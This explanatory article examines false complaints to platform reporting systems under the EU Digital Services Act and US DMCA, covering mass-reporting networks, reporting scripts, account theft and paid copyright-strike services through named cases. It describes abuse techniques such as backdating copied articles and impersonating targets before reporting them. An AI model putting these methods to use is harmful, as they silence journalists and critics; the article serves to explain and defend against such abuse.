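# False complaints to content reporting systems: how they work, what AI changes, and how to defend against them

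## How a content report becomes a removal

Social networks, video sites, search engines and online marketplaces carry far more material than their staff can review, so they rely partly on the public to point out what should be removed. A report is a message that asks a platform to act on a piece of content or an account. A flag is a short report that a user sends from a menu beside a post. A notice is a report that invokes a law and so puts legal duties on the platform.

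A false complaint is a report whose sender knows that the claim is untrue or does not care whether it is. False complaints can succeed because a platform has to rule quickly on facts that it usually cannot check. They can take down a news article, a rival's product page or a critic's whole account. Most of the defences that platforms have also burden people with a real grievance, including victims of threats, fraud and sexual abuse.

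### One report, from filing to appeal

Suppose a shop owner in Ghent finds a post on a large social network accusing her of selling stolen goods. She considers it illegal defamation and reports it to the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law on how platforms must handle such reports, governs most of what happens next.

A content report starts with a form. Under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), anyone may file one, and the form must be easy to find and use. Regulators have doubted that Meta's forms meet this requirement. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta's promises to simplify reporting and appeals on Facebook and Instagram became legally binding on 30 November 2026, giving Meta four months to carry them out. The headline of Euronews' *Meta muss illegale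 Inhalte auf Facebook und Instagram in zwei Klicks* (2026) put the target at two clicks.

The platform then checks that her notice is complete. It should explain why the post is illegal and give its exact web address. If the only explanation is "This is a lie about me", a reviewer has very little to go on. If she has left an email address, the platform must confirm receipt without undue delay.

The platform then sorts the queue by urgency. Companies disclose little about how they do this, but a credible death threat should come before a dispute about a shop. A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must also alert the authorities promptly.

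Software, a person or a combination of the two then decides. The DSA allows automated decisions as long as the platform tells the sender that it used automation. Besides deleting the post, the platform can make it less visible, cut off the uploader's income from it or suspend the account. In this case, the right decision depends largely on whether the shop really sells stolen goods, and nobody at the platform knows. If the accusation is true and the owner knows it, her complaint is false, but it looks the same to the reviewer as an honest one.

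If the platform removes the post, it sends the uploader a statement of reasons covering the facts relied on, the rule or law at issue, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. The statement names the complainant only where strictly necessary. The EU's data protection board holds that platforms should not have to identify people who report illegal content unless they strictly need to. According to EDPB (2026), some respondents to its consultation welcomed this as a protection for their privacy and safety. This anonymity protects a stalking victim from retaliation, but it equally protects someone who files a false complaint.

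Finally, either side can appeal free of charge for at least six months, and the platform may not decide the appeal by automated means alone. Micro and small firms are exempt from these appeal rules. Either side can then go to an independent dispute body, whose rulings are not binding, or to court. The platform has no duty to hear the uploader before it acts, so even a complaint that fails on appeal can keep content offline for days or weeks.

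### Three channels

The shop owner used the legal channel. She could instead have flagged the post, or an officially recognised organisation could have reported it for her through a privileged channel. The legal channel differs between the EU and the United States. The best-known US notice procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that covers only copyright.

| Channel | What the sender supplies | What the sender can expect |
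|---|---|---|
| In-app flag | A category from a menu; on some platforms, a few words of explanation | Whatever the platform chooses to promise, sometimes only a thank-you |
| DMCA copyright notice | A signature; the work; the location of the copy; contact details; a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised; a statement that the notice is accurate; a statement, under penalty of perjury, of authority to act for the owner | Prompt removal, if the host wants to keep its legal protection |
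| DSA notice | Reasons why the content is illegal; its exact location; name and email address, except for child sexual abuse offences; a statement of good-faith belief | A receipt, a timely decision and an explanation of how to contest it |
| Trusted flagger notice (DSA) | The same as any DSA notice, from an organisation that a national regulator has approved | The same, ahead of other people's notices |

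Flags take the least effort, but the amount varies by platform. A Reddit user picks one of 14 rule violations in a single step, while X leads the user through several questions (Shim and Jhaver, 2024, *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*).

The organisations in the privileged channel are called trusted flaggers. To qualify, an applicant must show expertise in a type of illegal content, independence from the platforms, and care and accuracy in its notices. It must also publish a yearly account of what it reported and what the platforms did. Platforms handle trusted flaggers' notices first because officials expect them to be more accurate than an average user's, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026)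 reports that there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026. They include child protection hotlines, consumer groups, fact-checkers, private anti-piracy firms and a few financial supervisors.

### Why a legal notice moves a platform more than a flag

A flag is a user's claim that someone broke the platform's own rules. Ignoring a flag usually just annoys the user, but ignoring a legal notice can expose the platform to legal liability.

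In the United States, section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code protects a host from paying damages when its users infringe copyright. One condition of this "safe harbour" is that the host, on receiving a proper notice, "responds expeditiously to remove, or disable access to" the material. The host can refuse, but it then gives up the protection for that item and would have to defend any lawsuit, in which the copyright owner would still have to prove infringement. Few companies have much reason to take that risk for a stranger's video, particularly as section 512 also frees the host from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material later proves lawful. For material that a user has stored on the service, this second protection applies only if the host promptly tells the user and respects a valid counter-notice, the uploader's formal statement that the removal was wrong.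 A host that follows these rules is therefore protected if it removes lawful material, but it could owe damages if it leaves infringing material up.

The sender risks less than the wording suggests. The penalty of perjury applies to the claim to act for the copyright owner, not to the claim that the material infringes. Someone who knowingly lies about infringement is liable for damages, but the victim has to sue and prove that the sender knew the claim was false. A host must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Platforms commonly carry this out by counting strikes, or recorded violations, so a few false notices can threaten an entire channel.

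Under Article 16 of the DSA, a notice gives a host knowledge of illegal content if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A host that has this knowledge and fails to act promptly can lose its exemption from liability for what users post. American law mainly requires a notice to have the right parts, while the EU also requires the illegality to be plain, which on paper makes the European rule harder to abuse. The shop owner's notice would probably fail the EU test, since her case rests on a disputed fact. A nervous reviewer may remove the post anyway, because keeping it carries some legal risk and removing it usually leads to nothing worse than an appeal. The DSA also requires platforms to decide objectively and with regard for freedom of expression, but in any single case a platform will feel that duty less sharply than the threat of a lawsuit.

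Platforms must handle notices from trusted flaggers first but are free to reject them. There is a current dispute over whether platforms treat these notices as orders in practice. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU border agency, should monitor social media and seek trusted flagger status, while also being able to ask national authorities for formal removal orders. According to Jahangir, 28 rights organisations objected that platforms would treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". In its own draft guidelines, the Commission warns of a similar confusion, giving the example of a platform that mistakes an authority's notices for orders.

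### Two errors that pull against each other

A platform can take down content that broke no rule or law (wrongful removal) or leave up content that was correctly reported (missed harm). Reducing both errors is hard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong, and its reviewers can sort them only by how convincing they look.

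| How the report looks | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 450 | 50 |
| Middling | 120 | 180 |
| Weak | 30 | 170 |

If the platform acts only on strong reports, it makes 50 wrongful removals and misses 150 harms. If it also acts on middling reports, missed harms fall to 30 but wrongful removals rise to 230. To reduce both errors, the platform needs better information about the middling reports, which means more evidence, more time or more skilled reviewers, all of which cost money. False complainants can also increase wrongful removals without any change in the platform's threshold. Someone who learns what a strong report looks like can make a wrong report look strong, moving it from the bottom row of the table to the top.

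Complaints that platforms miss harmful content are common and often justified. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, the European Commission faulted Meta over millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and provisionally found that users lacked adequate tools to report them. The Commission wants people to be able to report such advertisements easily and in bulk. That would help victims of fraud, but it would also let dishonest users submit false reports in bulk unless the platform added some other check.

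### Who files false complaints, and why

One obvious motive for a false report is to silence someone. Governments, their supporters and private groups all use reports against critics. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) cites a case study by Zhao and Chen of fans of Chinese celebrities who publicly coordinated reports on Weibo to get critical posts taken down. Harassers want to hurt a particular person, and getting that person's account suspended is an easy way to do it. Shim and Jhaver list political objection, coordinated takedowns and personal vendettas among the reasons people misuse flags.

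Other senders want money. A business can gain when a rival's listing vanishes during a busy week. An extortionist can file claims against a video maker and offer to withdraw them for a fee. Reputation firms charge clients to make unflattering articles disappear, and some use false claims to do it. Bulk senders are companies or programs that file reports in large numbers, usually for paying clients. They may have no grudge against anyone, but if their software matches titles carelessly and nobody checks the results, the wrong reports still count as false complaints because the sender does not care whether they are true.

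In an honest mistake, the sender believes the claim but is wrong, perhaps about copyright law or the platform's rules. Zhang (2024) warned in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, a summary based on 22 interviews from the same project as the longer paper, that users without guidance may come to treat the flag as a "dislike" button. Such users misunderstand the tool but aren't trying to deceive anybody.

Platforms have trouble telling whether a wrong report was deliberate. One man whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said he might flag a post without checking it if a friend he trusted asked him to. If the friend were lying, the man would be passing on a false complaint in good faith. A platform that punished every wrong report would punish many people like him, but excusing every wrong report as a mistake would also let deliberate liars go free. The usual compromise is to look for a pattern over many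 reports.

### What users understand about flagging

Most people who flag posts know little about what happens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, who had flagged at least one post in the previous month. A few were sure that software made every removal decision. Others pictured a team of investigators, and one thought moderators only checked the software's decisions. Only two seem to have consulted the written rules. The rest mostly followed their conscience and then picked the closest category. Three assumed a platform had removed a post because it no longer appeared in their feeds.

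Many participants also believed that a post is more likely to come down the more people flag it. Whether or not a platform works that way, the belief gives people a reason to recruit friends to flag posts, for good causes and bad ones. No participant admitted to misusing flags, but one had friends and colleagues whose accounts had been suspended after hostile groups reported them for spam or other invented offences. With 25 volunteers, the study cannot show how common such experiences are.

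Shim and Jhaver tested whether the design of a flagging form affects how people see the process. They had 2,936 American adults flag a post through one of 54 mock designs and then rate the process on a seven-point scale. Showing detailed community guidelines raised the rating for transparency from 5.15 to 5.44. Adding a text box for explaining the objection raised the sense of having a voice from 4.94 to 5.67. The box made flagging feel slightly more demanding (3.86 against 3.66) but did not measurably reduce people's stated willingness to flag again. Telling participants that a human or a bot would review the flag made no significant difference. In the open comments, 20 respondents asked platforms to prevent abuse of flags, and 60 asked them to protect the people who flag.

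The text box looks useful as a defence against false complaints, since it gives reviewers something to weigh and seems to deter few honest users. The experiment cannot show whether it would deter dishonest ones, because every post that participants could report broke a rule, so none of them had a false complaint to make.

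## Mass reporting of posts and accounts

Mass reporters organise many reports against one target to make a platform remove a post or close an account. They believe, as many of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees did, that more reports make removal more likely. The reports can come from many people who answer a call, or from one person who controls dozens of accounts. Platforms insist that the number of reports does not decide the outcome, while many people who have lost accounts are convinced that it does, and both can be right because of the way reviewers make mistakes.

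### What mass reporters try to trigger

The simplest rule to exploit is one that hides a post once a set number of accounts have reported it. In a hypothetical example, a social network can automatically hide any post that 20 accounts report over a weekend, then have a reviewer make the final decision on Monday. This helps the victim of a real death threat when no staff are on duty, but it also lets anyone with 20 accounts hide any post for two days. That may be long enough for their purposes if the post is about an election on Sunday.

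Strikes give attackers an opening even on a platform that ignores the number of reports and has a person check each one, because every report brings another review and another chance of a mistake. Suppose that reviewers wrongly uphold one false report in 50 and that three strikes close an account (both figures are again invented). A false report about one post will almost certainly fail, but someone who falsely reports 100 different posts by the same person has about a one in three chance of causing at least three strikes. With 200 posts, the chance is about three in four. Real odds will differ, since strikes often expire and reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same kinds of post. A platform can merge all the reports about one post into a single review, but this doesn't help when the reports are spread over many posts.

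When someone reports an account as fake, the platform may lock it and ask the holder to prove who they are. Most people can do that fairly quickly if they notice the request in time. But a dissident who writes under a pen name has to choose between showing identity papers to a company and losing the account.

### The networks that Meta removed

Meta can see which accounts file reports on Facebook and Instagram, so its investigations are the strongest evidence that people organise false reports. In July 2021 the company removed E47, a Vietnamese Facebook group whose organisers mobilised members to report posts they did not like, according to a Reuters story published by FX Empire, *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*.

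Later that year Meta removed a separate Vietnamese network that targeted activists and other public critics of the government. In *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, Gleicher writes that its members relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts to send hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets. Many also ran fake accounts that posed as the targets, then reported the real people as fakes, according to a Meta statement in Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*. Impersonation was among their most common claims, according to extracts from Meta's full report in a catalogue of disinformation techniques hosted by Hack Liberty. The network also advertised abusive services in its profiles, according to the same extracts, so some of the work may have been for hire.

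With this method, the attacker does not need to find anything wrong with the target's posts. A reviewer sees two accounts with the same name and many complaints about one of them, and has to work out which account is genuine. Gleicher does not say how many of the targets lost their accounts, so the case shows that the attempt was large and organised, but not whether it succeeded.

*Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Franklin and colleagues, 2023) describes a bigger operation in Bolivia. Meta removed 1,041 Facebook accounts, 450 Pages, 14 Groups and 130 Instagram accounts in late 2022. At least 2.3 million accounts followed one or more of the Pages, and the operators spent at least $1.1 million on advertising. Meta found links to the Bolivian government and the ruling party, the Movimiento al Socialismo (MAS), including people who claimed to belong to a group known as the "digital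 warriors". The accounts mostly spread propaganda through Pages that posed as independent news outlets, but some of the fake accounts also filed large numbers of false reports against news organisations and members of the opposition.

Supporters of the MAS rejected Meta's account. Pressenza's *Supporters of the ruling party are finding themselves deplatformed* includes a passage from the local outlet Kawsachun News that says all the banned accounts belonged to party supporters and calls the accusation an excuse. Real supporters can also file false reports, so this does not disprove the accusation. But Nimmo and colleagues give no figure for the false reports or for the Pages removed because of them, so outsiders mostly have to rely on Meta's account.

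Some of these campaigns fail. In the same publication, Nimmo and colleagues describe a network linked to the Cuban government that created fictitious personal brands, used them to attack government opponents, and called on people to report those opponents "with no success". Its Pages had at least 650,000 followers, so a large audience was not enough to get the critics removed. Meta has an interest in saying that attacks on its reporting system fail, but it did not say whether the Bolivian campaign worked.

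Newer cases are hard to find in Meta's publications. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers fraud, influence operations, security and AI, terrorist organisations and surveillance companies. It does not cover mass reporting, and the influence operations it describes used posts, comments and advertisements, not false complaints. Meta's standing page on threats, *Security*, still defines mass reporting separately, but its total of more than 200 networks removed since 2017 combines mass reporting with influence operations, cyber espionage and brigading. Outsiders cannot tell whether attackers have switched to other methods, whether Meta now blocks them routinely, or whether it has stopped writing about them.

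The August publication describes about 575,000 Facebook accounts that were mass-produced, mainly in Pakistan, and mostly left dormant. Meta believes they were meant for scammers to use once they had aged enough to look legitimate. Aged accounts would be just as useful for mass reporting, although Meta has not linked these accounts to any.

### Scripts for sale and stolen accounts

People other than governments and their supporters also use mass reporting. A script, a small program that repeats a task automatically, lets one person with several accounts file as many reports as a crowd. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Inside TikTok's mass reporting problem* (2021) describes scripts used against TikTok creators. One man who took part told the newspaper that he wanted to "eliminate" people who spread false information or made fun of others, citing vaccine conspiracy theories as an example. The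 newspaper could not confirm who he was. Sellers made conflicting claims about what their scripts could do, and experts doubted some of those claims. TikTok denied that the number of reports matters. Creators still feared the scripts because having a video removed can mean missing a chance to go viral or win a sponsor.

The evidence from Instagram is better because a journalist watched the attackers at work. For *The Insta-mafia*, an investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2021) followed a Telegram group of a few dozen teenagers who seemed to live mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. With freely available scripts, a single member could report an Instagram user hundreds of times, usually for spam, impersonation or self-harm. Kayser-Bril writes that Facebook suspended the account after several such reports.

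The group then stole suspended accounts. A 16-year-old calling himself Zen said he would email Facebook claiming to be an account's rightful owner. Facebook would ask for a photograph of him holding a handwritten code, then give him the account. He sold the accounts for $20 to $50 each, depending on the number of followers. Accounts with a few thousand followers could fetch up to $200 on resale sites. If Zen was telling the truth, the photograph proved little more than that a live person had sent the email, and a check meant to protect owners let him take their accounts.

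One of the targets was a Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 followers, whom Kayser-Bril calls Emma. People had reported her five or six times in two years, once for impersonating someone else, and she had always recovered the account. She had to switch to a business account before she could reach a person at Facebook. Kayser-Bril contacted her because her username had appeared in the Telegram group. Two days after they spoke, her account was gone, and it was still unavailable two months later. He could not see the reports, but the attackers had named her before she lost the account, which makes coincidence much less likely.

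A second group, in Pakistan, sold a browser extension for mass reporting on Facebook at $10 a licence. The free version came with a list of targets that the makers updated about twice a month. Kayser-Bril counted about 400 targets in 40 countries, among them members of the Ahmadiyya religious minority, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists, journalists and advocates of LGBTQ+ rights. Users mostly reported them as fake accounts or for religious hatred. An atheist in Belfast who was on the list said that Facebook had blocked hundreds of his posts over seven years, but he could not find out whether this group had ever reported him.

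Kayser-Bril's estimate of the scale of the problem has weaker support. He surveyed 75 British Facebook users, and 21 said that the platform had blocked or suspended them at some point. He says the sample is not representative, and the survey cannot show how many of the 21 had broken a rule. He infers from the dozens of scripts and thousands of video tutorials available that mass reporting probably affects thousands of Europeans, but scripts and tutorials measure interest in the tool better than they measure harm. He also thinks mass reporting is less common than insults and other kinds of harassment. Facebook declined to answer his detailed questions on the record and replied that it had invested heavily in detecting coordinated and automated reports.

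### How common are false flags?

For *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) conducted in-depth interviews with social media creators who had been mass reported. He treats mass reporting as a form of harassment that uses the platform's own rule-enforcement tools. Creators are easy to find because they have to stay visible to earn a living. After an attack, they have few places to turn, partly because a penalty on the account can also restrict their access to the platform's support. The harm lasts longer than that of an insult, which a creator can delete or ignore.

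These interviews cannot be used to estimate how common the attacks are. Meisner chose people because they had experienced mass reporting, so the sample excluded creators who lost a post for ordinary reasons and those who were unaffected by a wave of false reports and never noticed it. The study also depends on the creators being right about why the platform acted against them.

Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, concluded that users in general were not exploiting the flagging system on Yahoo Answers, a site where users answered one another's questions. They analysed 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013. They had expected that people might misuse flags, because flagging took a few clicks, users could file as many flags as they liked, and Yahoo did not penalise wrong ones. But the number of flags each user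 filed was closely correlated with the number that Yahoo's human inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for flags on questions and 0.92 for flags on answers, where 1 is the highest possible value.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not measure accuracy. If every user were wrong exactly half the time, a person who filed 100 flags would have 50 upheld, a person who filed 10 would have 5, and the correlation would still be 1. High values do suggest that Yahoo Answers had few prolific flaggers whose complaints nearly always failed, which is roughly the pattern a clumsy mass reporter would produce. A skilled one would not stand out, because false flags that fooled the inspector counted as valid. An inspector also checked reported content before Yahoo deleted it, so attackers could not get content removed just by filing enough flags. That may be part of the reason users behaved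 well.

Kayes and colleagues also found that Yahoo had suspended only a little over half of the 1% of users whose questions or answers drew the most flags. Busy users collected more valid flags simply because they posted more. When the researchers instead ranked users by how many upheld flags they had beyond what their activity would predict, Yahoo had suspended about 64% of the top 1%. Around 40% of all suspended users had never received a flag. A platform whose strike system closed accounts on a raw count of flags would therefore punish some of its most active contributors and miss many of the people it wanted to catch, even if every flag were honest.

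A smaller set of reports, which people read one at a time, gave different results. In November 2014 Twitter gave the nonprofit Women, Action, and the Media special status to pass on harassment reports, and the group opened a public form for three weeks. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) analyses the 811 reports that came in and counts 317 as genuine reports of harassment. The group forwarded 161 cases to Twitter, which acted on 55% of them, suspending 70 accounts, sending 18 warnings and deleting one account.

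Matias and colleagues sort the people in this material into ten overlapping types. One is the false flagger, who uses the process to silence or intimidate someone. Another pretends to be a victim to waste the reviewers' time, and a third uses the form to send the reviewers threats and abuse. The rest have some honest reason to write. They include targets of harassment by many accounts at once, friends acting for a victim, and bystanders.

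Not all of the 494 remaining reports were false complaints, because some senders only wanted to abuse whoever opened the message. The form was also unusually likely to attract such messages, since it belonged to a feminist group, opened during the GamerGate harassment campaign in the video game world, and got more than 200 news stories. Still, the project shows that a channel open to the whole public can receive more noise than genuine complaints, while Yahoo's figures suggest that a quiet channel with little at stake mostly does not. Neither study can give a rate for today's platforms, which are larger and depend much more on automated decisions.

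The Twitter project also found that most of the genuine reports came from people other than the victim. Honest reporting therefore often involves third parties reporting a stranger, sometimes many at once, which makes it harder to identify mass reporting by its pattern. Organised reports can also be true. Global Voices Advox's *The murder of a young girl in Ethiopia* (2024) describes how TikTok users coordinated reports against a man who had attacked a murdered girl's mother in his videos and claimed that she deserved to be raped. Some of them had old grievances against him, but that did not make their complaint untrue. A platform that gives coordinated reports less weight has to make sure that it does not also protect people like him.

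### Why targets cannot prove an attack

In March 2026, Ethiopian creators described what they saw as a wave of mass-reporting attacks on TikTok. In Inform Africa's *When AI Moderation Becomes a Weapon* (2026), several of them allege that people can buy reports and even account suspensions. The article says these allegations need verification. According to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* (2026), accounts with no earlier violations suddenly received a series of penalties, often during a rivalry or after contentious posts.

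When the centre invited it to respond, TikTok (2026) dismissed the evidence for mass-reporting services as "a few anecdotal opinions". It said it acts on violations of its rules, "not the number of reports we have received". It added that users could easily appeal, and that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed between October and December 2025.

TikTok's answer does not settle the matter. A platform can decide every case on its merits and still let the number of reports determine which videos reviewers look at and how often, and an attack through strikes requires only that. The 5% figure covers removals of every kind, so a few thousand successful attacks would barely change it. Videos whose owners never appealed probably count mostly as correct removals. Even a 4% restoration rate would mean four million reversals for every 100 million videos removed.

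Creators cannot tell whether mass reporting caused a removal either. When a platform removes a video, it notifies the owner and, at best, names the rule it applied. It keeps the reports hidden, with good reason, because complainants may need protection. An attacker gets more information than the target does. According to a filing by TikTok in California, people who report content can follow the outcome of their own reports in the app. This is useful to honest users, but it also lets dishonest ones learn which false claims work.

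Platforms also remove accounts wrongly without any attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's software has been deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal is often another automated system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one month a platform's software wrongly closes 500 accounts on its own, while mass reporters attack 100 others and get 20 of them closed. Only one in 26 of the 520 people who wrongly lost an account lost it to an attack, though far more may suspect one. Someone whose enemies had announced the attack, as Emma's did, has much better grounds for suspicion. So does a well-known dissident, but for creators who are always in some rivalry, nearly any penalty will coincide with one.

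Rogers explains in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* that researchers also struggle to reconstruct removals afterwards, so studies have relied largely on users' experiences and platforms' own disclosures. Reduced visibility is even harder to trace. Kayser-Bril mentions an Instagram user who found that her posts no longer appeared in the app's "explore" tab after someone reported her, but a single test like this cannot rule out a change in the ranking software as the cause.

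The DSA requires platforms to disclose limited information about complaints. Where relevant, a platform must disclose in its statement of reasons whether a legal notice prompted the decision, but not how many people complained. Platforms above a certain size must also publish how often they have suspended people from reporting for repeatedly sending plainly unfounded notices. This count includes only the offenders a platform catches, and it would miss a campaign in which a thousand people each send one false notice. Both requirements can exclude ordinary flags under a platform's own rules.

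A full answer would need the platforms' internal records: which accounts reported a target, how close together, from which devices, and what the reviewers decided each time. Meta used evidence of coordination to find the networks in Vietnam and Bolivia. Without such records, outsiders depend on attackers who boast, as the Telegram group did, or confess. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* describes an August 2026 confession by a person who had been paid to bring down several accounts, though most of the complaints in that campaign were copyright claims.

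## False copyright claims and paid removal services

A false copyright notice can succeed even when everyone at the platform follows the procedure, whereas mass reporting depends on reviewers' mistakes. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or films something, so no complete register of owners exists. A reviewer can judge from a post whether it contains a threat, but not who made it. American law does not require the host to find out, and its safe harbour gives the host a reason to remove material promptly, whoever the real owner is.

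The uploader then has to act to get the material restored. Under section 512, a counter-notice must include the uploader's name, address and telephone number, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and consent to be sued in an American federal court. The host passes it to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Even if an innocent uploader responds the same day, the material can be offline for two weeks or more.

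Publishers are worse off when the notice goes to a search engine. The article stays online, but people who search for it no longer find it. The duty to tell the uploader does not cover search results, so nobody has to warn the publisher. Google says it cannot always verify a request or notify a site's owner before removing a page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages*.

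### How people fake ownership

The simplest way to file a false copyright notice is to claim ownership of the work without offering proof. The sender names a real or invented person or company as the owner, and may cite an unrelated page as the original. Backdating takes more effort. The sender copies the target's article to another site, gives the copy an earlier date, and reports the real article as the copy. A sender can also file in the target's name, so that the notice names the actual owner.

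Some abusive notices may come from the real copyright owner. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) describes takedown requests against Nicaraguan news outlets that had published speeches by President Daniel Ortega. The government may well own such recordings, but reporting on a president's speech is often lawful without permission. The outlets eventually got their videos back.

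### Monitori's YouTube channel

Around the end of July 2026, the YouTube channel of Monitori, an independent Georgian news outlet, disappeared. In an email, YouTube cited copyright claims against three videos, which were about the Hermès handbags of a politician's wife, judges under sanctions, and cigarette tax changes that benefited a businessman linked to the government. YouTube deletes a channel at its third copyright strike. Extortionists had exploited this rule before, asking two Minecraft video makers for $75 to $400 not to file a third claim, according to MCV's *Extortionists target YouTubers in fraudulent copyright strike scam*.

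*‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) describes how Monitori's reporters tried to find the complainants. It was published by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative newsrooms that includes Monitori. One of the three accounts behind the claims used the name Ripu Singh, and YouTube's notification gave his email address. A reporter wrote to it, posing as a client who wanted a media outlet's videos taken down. Singh replied almost at once, asking for a link to the channel so that he could quote a price.

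The conversation moved to WhatsApp, on a number that an online directory lists under the name Aditya Singh. The man said he worked from India, his "agency" charged $3,000 to $5,000, and clients found him through referrals. "I terminated this channel," he said of Monitori. When the reporter revealed who she was and asked him to withdraw his complaints, he offered to do it for $380 per video, or $1,140 in total if he controlled all three claims.

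He very likely did file the complaint, since the reporter had reached him through the address on it, though he had reason to boast because he was trying to win a client. It is unknown who paid him. He said the order had come through another "vendor" and that he did not know the client. The people in the videos had obvious motives, but OCCRP found nothing that ties any of them to the payment.

YouTube restored the channel without answering questions. Days after YouTube removed it, Facebook took down Monitori's page over another bogus claim, from someone the reporters could not trace, and restored it when Monitori objected. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, also lost and recovered its Instagram page. The person who claimed to own its post about a presidential decree turned out to be a gamer in Pakistan. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group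 in Toronto, told OCCRP that people underestimate these attacks because, unlike bot comments, other users cannot see them.

False copyright claims can take down Facebook pages just as quickly. An administrator of The Red July, a Bangladeshi archiving group, said that its two main pages, with about 300,000 and 125,000 followers, received eight to ten copyright strikes at the same time. Meta suspended the pages almost immediately, before the administrators could respond, according to Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026).

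### A news story removed from Google

On 25 March 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys news websites and uses their reputation with Google to promote online casinos. *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026) reported that by 30 March a Google search for the story's exact headline no longer found it. An unnamed sender had told Google that the story copied "our entire content word for word" and had cited a 2024 article in The Verge, a technology publication, as the original. The Verge had not complained, and the two articles were obviously different. Google removed a follow-up story by Search Engine Land, a trade site, in the same way. It restored both stories by 31 March, about a day after Press Gazette asked it for comment.

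In June, a sender called DRF Corp persuaded Google to remove a second Press Gazette story, about AI-generated reporters on football websites that Clickout had bought. The notice claimed that the story copied a Reddit post about casinos, which was only a month old and had since been removed. *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026) quotes wording from the notice that is almost identical to wording in the March notice, so the two notices probably share an author or at least a template. Google restored the story by 2 July. It did not notify Press Gazette of either removal, and search professionals following the case noticed that the articles were missing. Waugh found that DRF had filed more than 10,000 requests with Google.

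Clickout Media had an obvious reason to want these stories gone, but Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) notes that nobody has established who sent the notices. It also describes Google as much more aggressive than most sites at rejecting bad notices. If so, an obviously mismatched claim got past one of the more careful companies.

### The dog book lawsuit

The fullest account of a paid removal service at work comes from a bookseller's lawsuit in a Florida federal court, which Van der Sar reported on in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* (November 2026). No court has tested the allegations, and the defendants have not yet appeared.

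Two Miami publishers, trading as The Dog Book and Remus Collection, sell $120 photo books about dog breeds. In August Remus accused The Dog Book of infringing its copyrights, which The Dog Book disputed. According to the complaint, a principal of Remus and others then asked their Instagram followers to report The Dog Book for fraud, and on 7 September Instagram suspended its account. Remus's lawyer agreed in writing that the company would stop calling The Dog Book a scam. A day later Instagram took down The Dog Book's first replacement account.

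This was ordinary mass reporting until early October, when Meta received six copyright notices against The Dog Book's pictures of Yorkshire terriers, dachshunds and other dogs. All six correctly named "The dog book" as the owner, so a reviewer who checked only whether the named owner had made the pictures would have found nothing wrong. The notices were suspicious because the company appeared to be reporting its own posts. Meta acted on them.

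In mid-October a man using the name Ashmit Ashmit wrote to The Dog Book and took responsibility for the strikes. He said a client was paying him $1,000 to get the company banned from Facebook and Instagram. He proposed that The Dog Book take its own pages offline for 30 hours so that he could collect his fee, and promised to withdraw the strikes afterwards. The Dog Book tried this over a weekend, but the man complained that 18 hours offline had not been enough to get him paid, and threatened to take down the Instagram account.

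When The Dog Book asked who the client was and listed Remus and its principals, the man answered "Yes". That is weak evidence, since The Dog Book had suggested the names and he wanted its cooperation. He also forwarded messages that, according to the complaint, came from the person directing the campaign. One said the payment was for a definitive ban. The Dog Book says that its Facebook accounts have since drawn more than 400 reports for sexually explicit content, though it posts only about dogs and books, and it estimates its losses at more than $600,000. Van der Sar knows of no earlier American lawsuit against a seller of takedowns.

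### Backdating against Tanzanian activists

Shortly before Tanzania's election on 28 October 2020, Twitter suspended an account called Kigogo, whose anonymous owner published allegations of official corruption to nearly 400,000 followers. Twitter cited more than 300 copyright complaints, according to the BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'*. In one instance, Kigogo said, the complainants had copied more than 1,000 of the account's tweets to three websites and then claimed the tweets infringed their copyright.

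For an anonymous critic, filing a counter-notice can be more dangerous than the removal. Kigogo complained to Twitter and got what looked like automated replies. To contest the claims with a counter-notice, Kigogo would have had to give an address and telephone number, which Twitter said it would share with the complainant. Kigogo refused because several Tanzanian officials had publicly said they were looking for the person behind the account.

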